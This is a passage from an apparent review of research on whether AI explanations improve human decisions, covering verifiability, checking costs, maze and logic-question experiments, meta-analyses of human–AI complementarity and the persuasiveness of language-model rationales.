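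Whether a reason can be checked also depends on the user. Fok and Weld draw on research into how groups solve problems, which found that a member with the right answer can persuade the others if those others know enough to recognise it. "The nodule has grown" is a checkable reason for a physician who can compare two scans, but not for most patients.

### A table of 29 results

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. For each result, the table records whether the explanation "enables verification" and whether the person and the AI did better together than either alone.

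| Explanation enables verification | Complementary performance | Results | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Feature weights for predicting reoffending, income or apartment prices |
| No | Yes, but also without the explanation | 3 | Highlighted words in product reviews, rationales for logic questions |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Paths through mazes, rationales for trivia questions |

The match is perfect if we leave out the three results in the middle row, where the AI's recommendations and confidence scores were enough. That is impressive if someone judged verifiability without knowing how each study had turned out. But the table comes with no rule for deciding which explanations enable verification, and Fok and Weld do not report using independent raters.

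Some of the verdicts are hard to predict from the tasks alone. Two of the studies gave people rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts. The table has "no" for the one by Parrish and colleagues and "yes" for the one by Bowman and colleagues, in which people could interact with the AI. Follow-up questions may well make an answer easier to check, but Fok and Weld also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, and a yes-or-no column doesn't show how checkable an answer had to be for a "yes". The "no" for logic questions is also surprising, since the question contains everything needed to check the answer.

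*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), the source of the maze result, mainly measured how often people accepted wrong advice. It compared accuracy with and without explanations but had no group that worked without the AI, so it does not establish complementary performance.

The table is therefore better evidence that explanations of a model's process usually fail than that the others succeed because users can verify them. To test the theory properly, researchers would first measure how quickly and accurately people can check answers with each explanation, and then see whether this predicts joint performance. Without that separate measurement, they may classify an explanation as enabling verification mainly because it helped.

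### Helping without revealing the answer

Guo and colleagues reject the second step of the argument. They object that verifiability and usefulness are equivalent only if the explanation directly reveals the true state, such as whether the patient has cancer. An explanation can also be informative when combined with the prediction and the case. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when its heatmap falls on the lung, but only 50% of the time when it falls on a surgical clip. Neither heatmap reveals whether the patient has cancer, but a physician who knows these rates can give the prediction more weight when the heatmap falls on the lung.

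This objection succeeds if checking an answer means establishing that it is right, but Fok and Weld require less than that. They expect even a highlight covering only 90% of a maze's path to help, because it makes the rest easier to find. By that standard, a heatmap that raises or lowers the probability that a prediction is right allows a partial check, so the two positions differ less than they seem to. But Fok and Weld's theory then rules out less, because almost anything that helps a user judge advice allows some checking.

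Part of the disagreement comes from different measures of success. Guo and colleagues call an explanation useful if people decide better with it than without it. Heatmaps met this standard in Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. But people who saw the heatmaps were still less accurate than the AI alone, so Fok and Weld count the result as a failure in their table.

The objection still identifies an exception. A warning that an adviser is unreliable for patients with scars from old infections does not let a physician check any particular recommendation. But it can help her decide when to rely on her own judgement, and so do better than either she or the adviser would alone. The second step is therefore too strong for advisers whose weaknesses users can learn to recognise. It is more plausible when the explanation is a heatmap or a list of weights and the user has no idea when the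 model tends to fail.

### What checking costs

Even an explanation that users can check is of no use if they don't check it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that accepting advice can be rational even for someone who would have been more likely to get the answer right alone. In their model, a right decision earns a reward γ, a wrong one incurs a penalty β, and working out a case costs λ in time and effort. If the advice is right with probability P_AI and the user's own answer would be right with probability P_H, the user gains most by accepting the advice whenever

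P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

If the reward and penalty are both 1 and the effort is equivalent to a loss of 0.2, the last term is 0.1. A user who would be right 85% of the time by working out the case then gains 0.50 on average by doing so, but 0.52 by accepting advice that has a 76% chance of being right. The distortion shrinks as the effort falls or the stakes rise.

This model has only two options, accepting the advice or solving the case. An explanation can add a third, which is to check the advice at a cost κ, accept it if it is right and solve the case if it is wrong. If the check never fails, this option is worth

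P_AI γ + (1 − P_AI) [P_H γ − (1 − P_H) β − λ] − κ.

The table applies this to mazes, with invented costs. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the reward and penalty are both 1. In the easy maze, the user is always right without the AI, and solving and checking each cost 0.05. In the hard maze, the user is right 80% of the time without the AI, and solving costs 0.60. Checking costs 0.05 if the AI draws its path on the maze, but 0.30 if it writes the path as a list of directions.

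| | Accept unchecked | Solve alone | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, drawn path | 0.60 | **0.95** | 0.94 |
| Hard maze, drawn path | 0.60 | 0.00 | **0.75** |
| Hard maze, written path | **0.60** | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The explanation changes the best strategy only in the hard maze with a drawn path. The user hardly needs help in the easy maze, and checking written directions in the hard maze is too much work.

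### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues found much the same pattern in five studies with 731 online participants. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits was connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right in 80% of the main test mazes. People working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time, so participants had no reason to defer to the AI as clearly better than they were. The researchers defined overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

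The first study used easy, medium and hard mazes, on grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Without explanations, people overrelied on the AI more in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. Highlighting the AI's path made no clear difference to overreliance in either, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes. In the hard mazes, highlighting the path reduced overreliance and, according to an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy.

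Next, the researchers replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right", which participants had to trace through the maze themselves. Overreliance was higher with the directions than with the highlighted path, and in an exploratory comparison the researchers found no difference between the directions and no explanation. The directions described the same path as the highlighting, so overreliance rose because they took more work to use.

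The third study made the AI's errors more obvious. When the highlighted path crossed a wall, one version ended the path there and the other continued it in blue. None of the 15 people who saw the blue version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people reject advice when they can easily see it is wrong.

In the fourth study, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each right answer earned a 50-cent bonus than when it earned one cent. The last study estimated how many credits people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving mazes without an explanation and earning fewer for solving them with one, and the researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a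 highlighted path than for written directions.

These results support the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that this explains earlier disappointing results, because in many experiments reading and judging the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

The mazes were an unusually favourable test, though, because whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so a careful user could always catch the error. Real advisers can give convincing reasons for wrong answers.

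Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested a more realistic check. Participants judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from articles about animal conservation, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that a search algorithm matched most closely to the answer, and a third had an explanation from a language model.

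The passages and the explanations both saved time. People with the passages judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with the explanations missed more errors. A passage lets the user compare the answer with the source itself rather than with the model's account of it. But the researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones they had planted, so its explanations may have been more one-sided than usual. The researchers also suggest that the full article may be better when an answer is complex.

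### Making people think first

An explanation meant to help users check advice can also distract them from checking it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking while people considered an AI's recommendations for shift plans. When explanations were available, participants looked at them more and at the plan less. The researchers interpret this as participants reading the explanation instead of checking the plan. Participants liked the explanations, but having them did not significantly change their acceptance of the advice or their confidence in their decisions.

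Designers can make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing functions from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt quick judgements. In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI was right about which ingredient to remove in 75% of cases.

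Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence score. The three forcing designs made people decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Their results did not differ significantly, so the table combines them. Ratings range from 1 to 5.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
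|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Users could in principle catch the AI's errors by comparing its explanation with the photograph. The AI went wrong by overlooking the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a user could notice, for example, that the rice was missing. Few people did so when the suggestion appeared immediately. With forcing, more people found the right ingredient, but still far fewer than among those who worked without the AI.

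Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. Judging from the percentages, users' accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the gain when it was wrong. One would expect this if forcing makes any advice, good or bad, less convenient to accept without making the explanation easier to check.

Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex. They also rated these designs slightly lower for trust and preference, but those differences were not significant. The correlations between ratings and performance are stronger evidence of a trade-off. People who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use the system, did worse when the AI was wrong.

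Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy demanding mental work with people who do not. On meals where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove.

An experiment by Holstein and colleagues suggests that paying people to work independently is worthwhile mainly where an AI's advice is likely to be wrong. The 180 participants classified distorted images with an AI's help. The standard scheme paid 6 pence for each right answer. A second paid 3 pence, plus another 3 if the participant had chosen to answer without the AI. A third also paid 3 pence, but added a 6-pence bonus for independent right answers only on images where the AI had low confidence. This targeted bonus reduced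 overreliance and improved joint performance, whereas the flat bonus led some people to pursue the extra money at the expense of accuracy.

### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Language models can write a rationale for almost any recommendation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found one task in which such rationales helped a great deal. They gave 80 university science and engineering students ten difficult logic questions from the American law-school admission test and paid them for each right answer. The researchers chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 got six right and four wrong.

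All four groups of 20 students saw the model's answer. One group saw nothing else, and the other three also saw either the model's explanation, an explanation written by experts, or the model's stated probability for each option. In the table, "recovered" means that a student chose the right answer when the model's was wrong.

| | Accuracy | Agreed when the model was right | Recovered when it was wrong |
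|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The model's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 percentage points. About 16 of those points came from students accepting more of the model's right answers, and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones. Because students improved on both, greater willingness to follow the model can't explain the whole gain. Students also did better than the model alone, but even with the most effective kind of help, they corrected fewer than half of its errors.

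The prompt may be part of the reason. Cohen and colleagues asked the model to write one or two sentences on every answer option, including how it related to the argument in the question. Students could therefore compare the explanation for the recommended option with those for the other options, and check them against the text. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, although their table lists rationales for logic questions as not enabling verification. The expert explanations came from one of the experiments in that table, and they helped students much less than the model's did. Whether a user can check an explanation seems to depend on how it is written as well as on the task.

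The study had no group that answered the logic questions without AI, so it does not show whether students with explanations did better than they would have alone. The researchers also set the model's accuracy by choosing the questions, and a model that makes fewer or subtler errors might be harder to correct. The model's stated probabilities were of little use because they were often very high for wrong answers.

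The second task was a set of visual puzzles in which a pattern of shapes has a missing panel. The 100 students worked in groups of 20, including one group with no AI, which got 24.6% of the puzzles right. The groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding extra information to the AI's answer made no significant difference. Since the AI was again right 60% of the time, students with its help did no better than they would have done by copying it. Students given language-model explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences in recovery between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

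A smaller study, with 27 students, used the same kind of puzzle but showed the information in stages. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when students saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

The two tasks differ much as written directions differ from a highlighted path. A student can check a sentence about an argument directly against the argument, but has to turn a sentence about rotating shapes back into an image before checking it. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason, but they used different models and prompts for the two tasks, so we can't tell from their results which difference mattered.

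## Whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone

To show complementary performance, a study has to compare a person and an AI together with both the person alone and the AI alone. If a hospital's physicians improve with an AI adviser but still make more mistakes than the adviser alone, the hospital could make fewer mistakes by following the adviser's advice every time.

### How much there is to gain

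Suppose a physician answers 100 yes-or-no questions before she sees an adviser's answers. In the first column of the table, she and the adviser are equally accurate, and in the second the adviser is much more accurate.

| | Equal accuracy | Much better adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 |
| Only the physician right | 15 | 5 |
| Only the adviser right | 15 | 25 |
| Neither right | 10 | 10 |
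| Physician's score alone | 75 | 65 |
| Adviser's score alone | 75 | 85 |
| Score with perfect selection | 90 | 90 |
| Disagreements she must settle correctly to beat both | 16 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

When the two are equally accurate, each gets 75 of 100 cases right alone, and the physician would get 90 right if she always knew whose answer to use. She would normally still get the other 10 wrong, because she and the adviser agree on the wrong answer and nothing prompts her to look again. An explanation might occasionally expose a shared mistake, for example by giving an absurd reason for a conclusion she had reached herself. If a question has more than two options, she and the adviser can also choose different wrong answers, and the disagreement may lead her to the right one.

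Leaving those exceptions aside, her score with the adviser is

B + r_A × A + r_P × P.

B is the number of cases that both get right, A the number that only the adviser gets right, and P the number that only the physician gets right. The two rates are the reliance measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed: r_A is the share of A in which she adopts the adviser's answer, and r_P is the share of P in which she keeps her own. She beats the adviser only if

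r_P × P > (1 − r_A) × A,

which means that she corrects more of its mistakes than she adds. This is much harder with the better adviser. She could keep 4 of her 5 right answers and still do no better than the adviser if she rejected 4 of the 25 answers that it alone got right.

The highest accuracy a person and an AI can reach by choosing between their answers depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If each is right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only about 6% of cases, so always choosing the right answer when either has it would give about 94% accuracy. If they are wrong in exactly the same cases, choosing between their answers can't raise accuracy above 75%.

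### An experiment with equally accurate partners

Researchers used to test explanations mainly by asking whether they made people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that this did not compare the person and AI together with the AI alone. They listed eight earlier results in which explanations had seemed to help, and in all eight the AI alone did better than the person and AI together. When predicting dangerously low blood oxygen, for example, people alone scored 0.66, people with the AI scored 0.78, and the AI alone scored 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

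Bansal and colleagues chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to leave more room for the two together to do better than either alone. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or to answer 20 logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot tests, unaided people had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the logic questions. Participants who judged reviews could earn an extra bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying the AI.

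Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and the rest also saw one of these explanations:

- a case for the recommended answer only
- a case for each of the two leading answers
- an "adaptive" explanation, which added the case for the second answer only when the AI was less confident.

The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. The researchers took the arguments from a preparation book or wrote them themselves, because they found no automated method that produced reasonable ones.

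Every group with AI help did better than both the AI alone and people alone. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. People who also saw an explanation supporting that answer scored 88%. No type of explanation led to significantly better scores than the AI's answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks, even though more participants called the AI's help useful when it came with adaptive explanations written by an expert (70% against 57% on beer reviews).

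On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations that argued for the recommended answer led people to accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which left the average flat. The adaptive explanations made people disagree more often when the AI was unsure, but they did not disagree selectively enough to raise their scores.

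Book reviews were an exception, as people did about 5% better with the explanation than with confidence alone when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot these mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious errors. The logic questions were probably a harsher test than usual, because the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option in the same style, so even wrong recommendations came with a well-made argument. The AI was also far weaker than current models. Cohen and colleagues had to select questions from the same exam to make ChatGPT-5 fail on four out of ten.

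### What the pooled experiments show

A single experiment reflects its own tasks and participants, so researchers have pooled many in meta-analyses. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These yielded 370 effects because many experiments had several conditions or measures. To put the effects on one scale, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 worse).

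The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. When people were better, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks.

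| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people had followed the AI in a random share of the bird photographs, their accuracy would have been between 73% and 81%. They reached 90% by choosing well between its answers and their own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, and that people who are bad at it don't know enough to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

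About 85% of the effects came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In these tasks, a person and an AI together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. In tasks such as writing text or making images, they did 0.19 better, but with only 34 effects, this gain could be due to chance. Results did not differ significantly between experiments that gave explanations and those that did not.

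Most of those systems were not generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI and found much the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted 1,955 effects from 420 of them. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 effects, from 54 experiments, came with a measure of the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A separate AI agent rechecked the means, standard deviations and sample sizes from another 30 and found no errors. The analysis also left out work that had not been peer reviewed, so it lags behind the newest models.

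*AutoAnalysis* found that AI improved people's performance over working alone by more in experiments where the AI explained itself. This is weak evidence for explanations, because those experiments may also have had better AI or easier tasks. Haag's analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles avoided much of this problem by requiring a control group within each study. It measured the share of decisions that people got right. People given advice with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no support, but only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16) higher than people given advice alone. On the beer reviews, where scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations would be less than half a percentage point.

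Even that figure is probably too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on factors such as whether it assigned participants at random and reported all its results. The benefit of explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. By type of explanation, the benefit was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

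| | Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | Haag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only | Predictive models |
| With AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 | +0.52, with explanations |
| With AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 | Not measured |
| Explanations | No significant difference between experiments | Larger gains over people alone | +0.09 over advice alone |

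In the studies behind Haag's 0.09, participants classified cases, judging whether a defendant would reoffend, a borrower would repay, a mushroom was edible or an online comment was toxic. Most of the explanations came from techniques such as LIME and SHAP. The analysis did not cover rationales from language models, so it doesn't contradict the large gain that Cohen and colleagues found with them on logic questions. Some control groups saw the AI's confidence as well as its answer, and it was harder to improve on their decisions by adding explanations than on those of groups that saw only the answer.

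These averages don't predict what a given adviser will do. In the 2024 analysis, about 98% of the variation in the main result reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The experiments also cover only the arrangements researchers chose to study. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and then decided, and only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance.

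### Why the average is small

People and AI systems often fail on the same cases, but this accounts for only part of the shortfall. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues also measured how often the two disagreed in their ten datasets of yes-or-no judgements. On average, only the AI was right in 21% of cases, and only the person was right in 13%. Since the AI was right 77% of the time overall, both were right in about 56% of cases and both were wrong in about 10%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 7%. The overlap in errors lowers the best accuracy a pair could reach, by choosing the right answer whenever either had it, by about 3 percentage points, to 90%.

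Poor selection lowers the score far more. People adopted only 34% of the AI's right answers that contradicted their own, and they kept 80% of their own right answers when the AI was wrong. On the averages above, their score is therefore 56 + 0.34 × 21 + 0.80 × 13, or about 73.5%. This is higher than the 69% they score alone, but lower than the AI's 77% and far below the 90% they could reach by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

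One possible reason is that most experiments give people no chance to learn when the AI is reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants the right answer after each case. The table compares the person and AI together with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations.

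| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Experiments with explanations | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Among experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. This is plausible, because a physician who sees a heatmap on a surgical clip doesn't learn what it means unless she later finds out that the model was wrong. Berger and colleagues also cite an objection from Hullman and colleagues, who argue that researchers in many experiments withhold information that even an ideal decision-maker would need to find the right answer, and then blame the participants for bias.

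The evidence for this conclusion is still thin. The +0.30 is based on 24 effects, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment in the set varied feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. The direction of the result did hold when the researchers adjusted for other study features one at a time. Bansal and colleagues told participants whether they were right after every item, and explanations still gave no benefit beyond that of the confidence score. A person and an AI can therefore do better together than either alone in an experiment with feedback and explanations, even if the explanations contributed nothing. Feedback is also harder to get at work than in an experiment. For example, a physician who decides against a biopsy may not learn for years that the patient had cancer.

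People also misjudge their own knowledge, and an explanation of the AI may correct this. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports an experiment in which 149 German estate agents chose, for each of four apartments, whether to estimate the listing price themselves or leave it to an AI without seeing its prediction. Half had first seen charts of how features such as floor area affected the AI's predictions in general.

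The agents who had not seen the charts expected to get 54.2% of their estimates within 10% of the true price, but got only 10.8%. Those who had seen the charts expected 43.7% and got 14.4%, which was not a significant improvement in skill. They were less overconfident, by 29.3 percentage points rather than 43.3, mainly because they expected less of themselves. As a result, they delegated more often and more effectively. In this experiment and a second one, in which 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted loan repayments, the effect appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from the participant's own.

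Here people learned something about themselves from the charts, an effect that most tests of explanations do not measure. But the agents were so inaccurate that almost anything that lowered their confidence would have improved their decisions. If the AI had learned a spurious pattern, the same surprise could have led competent people to give up good judgements.

### Keeping the judgements apart

If people choose badly between their own answer and the AI's, one remedy is to combine the answers by a fixed rule. In what Berger and colleagues call the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but the second person judges only the disputed cases.

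If each person is right with probability p_H, the AI with probability p_AI, and their errors are unrelated, the tree is right with probability

p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × p_H + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × p_H.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If both people and the AI are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the tree is right about 84% of the time. The gain is smaller if they tend to make the same errors.

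Berger and colleagues tested the tree on their ten datasets, which contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. They took the judgements people had made without AI and calculated the tree's result for every possible pair. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. Four datasets also included advice with explanations, in 16 conditions. The tree did better than people given this advice in 11 conditions, about equally well in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from the fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were barely better than chance and so made poor tiebreakers. Among dermatologists judging skin lesions, explanations did not improve on plain advice, while the tree added 3 points.

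The tree does better because it uses more of the AI's right answers. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, while 34% of people given the same advice changed their minds. But the tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people given advice, so the tree was about 12 points less accurate than those people when the AI was wrong. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. It would be a poor choice where an AI's few mistakes do the most harm.

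The comparison also favours the tree somewhat, because the tree uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A hospital could instead use that time for a second opinion from a physician who has seen the AI's advice, but the analysis did not test this option. The tree also does not guarantee complementary performance. On the averages above, it would score about 77%, roughly the same as the AI alone. Its results depend heavily on the tiebreaker's accuracy. The least accurate third of people did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice if the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third, but 1 point worse if the tiebreaker was as weak as they were.

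### When the AI is much better than the person

The more accurate the AI is, the less a person can add by choosing between its answers and their own. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that, judged only on what the experiments measured, using the person alone or the AI alone would on average have been better than combining them. An explanation that persuades people to follow a more accurate AI more often still raises their accuracy, but only towards the level the AI reaches on its own.

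That argument assumes that the AI is allowed to decide. Where law or ethics requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with the same person working without the AI, and the gains over that are substantial. Explanations could be worth having if they improved the person's decisions a little more. But Haag's results suggest that most of the gain comes from the advice itself, and in Lai and Tan's experiment a plain statement of the AI's accuracy helped more than a heatmap did.

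Another answer is to stop asking the person to review every case. Explanations could show people where their judgement is weak, as they did for the estate agents, so that people know which cases to hand to the AI. Or an organisation could divide the task and give the person and the AI the parts each does best. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the work showed larger gains over people alone, and better results relative to whichever of the person or the AI was stronger alone. These comparisons were between different experiments, so something other than the division of labour may have caused the difference.

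The best reason to keep a person who is less accurate overall is that some mistakes are much worse than others. Vaccaro and colleagues give radiology and bail decisions as examples. Suppose an AI makes 5 mistakes in 100 cases, and one of them does as much harm as 50 ordinary mistakes. A physician who reviews its advice catches that one but adds 10 ordinary mistakes. Accuracy falls from 95% to 86%, but total harm falls from 54 to 14. An explanation that helped her recognise the dangerous case would be valuable even if it did not improve her overall accuracy. Many of the pooled experiments measured only overall accuracy, which counts every mistake equally, so they cannot show whether explanations help in this way.

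## Explanations that persuade whether or not the advice is right

An explanation can persuade users to accept advice without informing them about whether it is right. Persuasion here means a change in acceptance that does not depend on whether the advice is correct. An explanation informs users if it widens the gap between how often they accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

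Social scientists usually define persuasion by intention. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an intentional attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, typically through language and without coercion. A definition based on effects is easier to apply to AI advisers, because researchers can count how often people accept advice but can't easily establish what a system intends.

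Persuasion can still raise accuracy if the adviser is usually right, as it may have done in Lai and Tan's experiment. If an adviser is right in a share p of yes-or-no cases, a rise of Δ in acceptance of right and wrong advice alike changes accuracy by

pΔ − (1 − p)Δ = (2p − 1)Δ.

A 10-point rise in acceptance raises accuracy by 8 points if the adviser is right 90% of the time, leaves it unchanged if the adviser is right half the time, and lowers it by 4 points if the adviser is right 30% of the time.

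### A model can argue for any answer

Language models make persuasion a more serious problem, because they can write a fluent rationale for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Bansal and colleagues could not automate this in 2020, but by 2024 it took only a prompt. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 12 factual questions, each once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and asked it to explain why the answer was correct. All the one-paragraph explanations needed only minor edits, and nine of the 12 defending a wrong answer contained no contradiction.

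Training may add to the problem. Developers tune language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Training can therefore reward a satisfying explanation even when the answer is wrong.

### Rationales that raised reliance but not accuracy

Marusich and colleagues tested whether more persuasive rationales lead to worse decisions. Their 320 online participants read a short table of facts about a person and predicted either if the person's income was above a threshold or if the person, a student, would pass a course. They were advised by the language model GPT-4o, whose predictions were right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. A quarter of the participants saw only the model's prediction. The others also saw a rationale written by the model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant judged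 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

Only the neutral rationales made people follow the model significantly more often than the prediction alone did, although the researchers had expected the more persuasive styles to raise reliance and lower accuracy. The increase was slightly smaller with the persuasive style, and reliance declined with the extreme style, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

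An exploratory analysis suggests why accuracy stayed flat. People who saw only predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. With rationales, people followed more of both, and in some groups the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. This pattern is stronger evidence of persuasion than the flat accuracy is. If the model is right 70% of the time and persuasion alone raises reliance by 5 points, accuracy rises by only 2 points, which could easily have gone undetected in the experiment. Lack of feedback can't explain the result, although Berger and colleagues had suggested that explanations help mainly when people learn the outcomes.

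The format of an explanation may matter as much as its content. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) studied 283 people's predictions of whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then switch. Some also saw which facts had influenced the AI most, shown as colours in the data table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. When the AI disagreed with them, their odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation (95% interval 2 to 22), while the colours made no significant difference. Format may not be the only cause, because the researchers tested the text and the bar chart in a later round with a different model.

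Text explanations persuaded people without experience of AI almost regardless of whether the AI was right. These people switched to its answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. Many participants barely read the explanations. They spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases, and 87% of those tested missed an instruction hidden in an explanation. But it appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read closely.

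### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictitious assistant called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources.

| What participants saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
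|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
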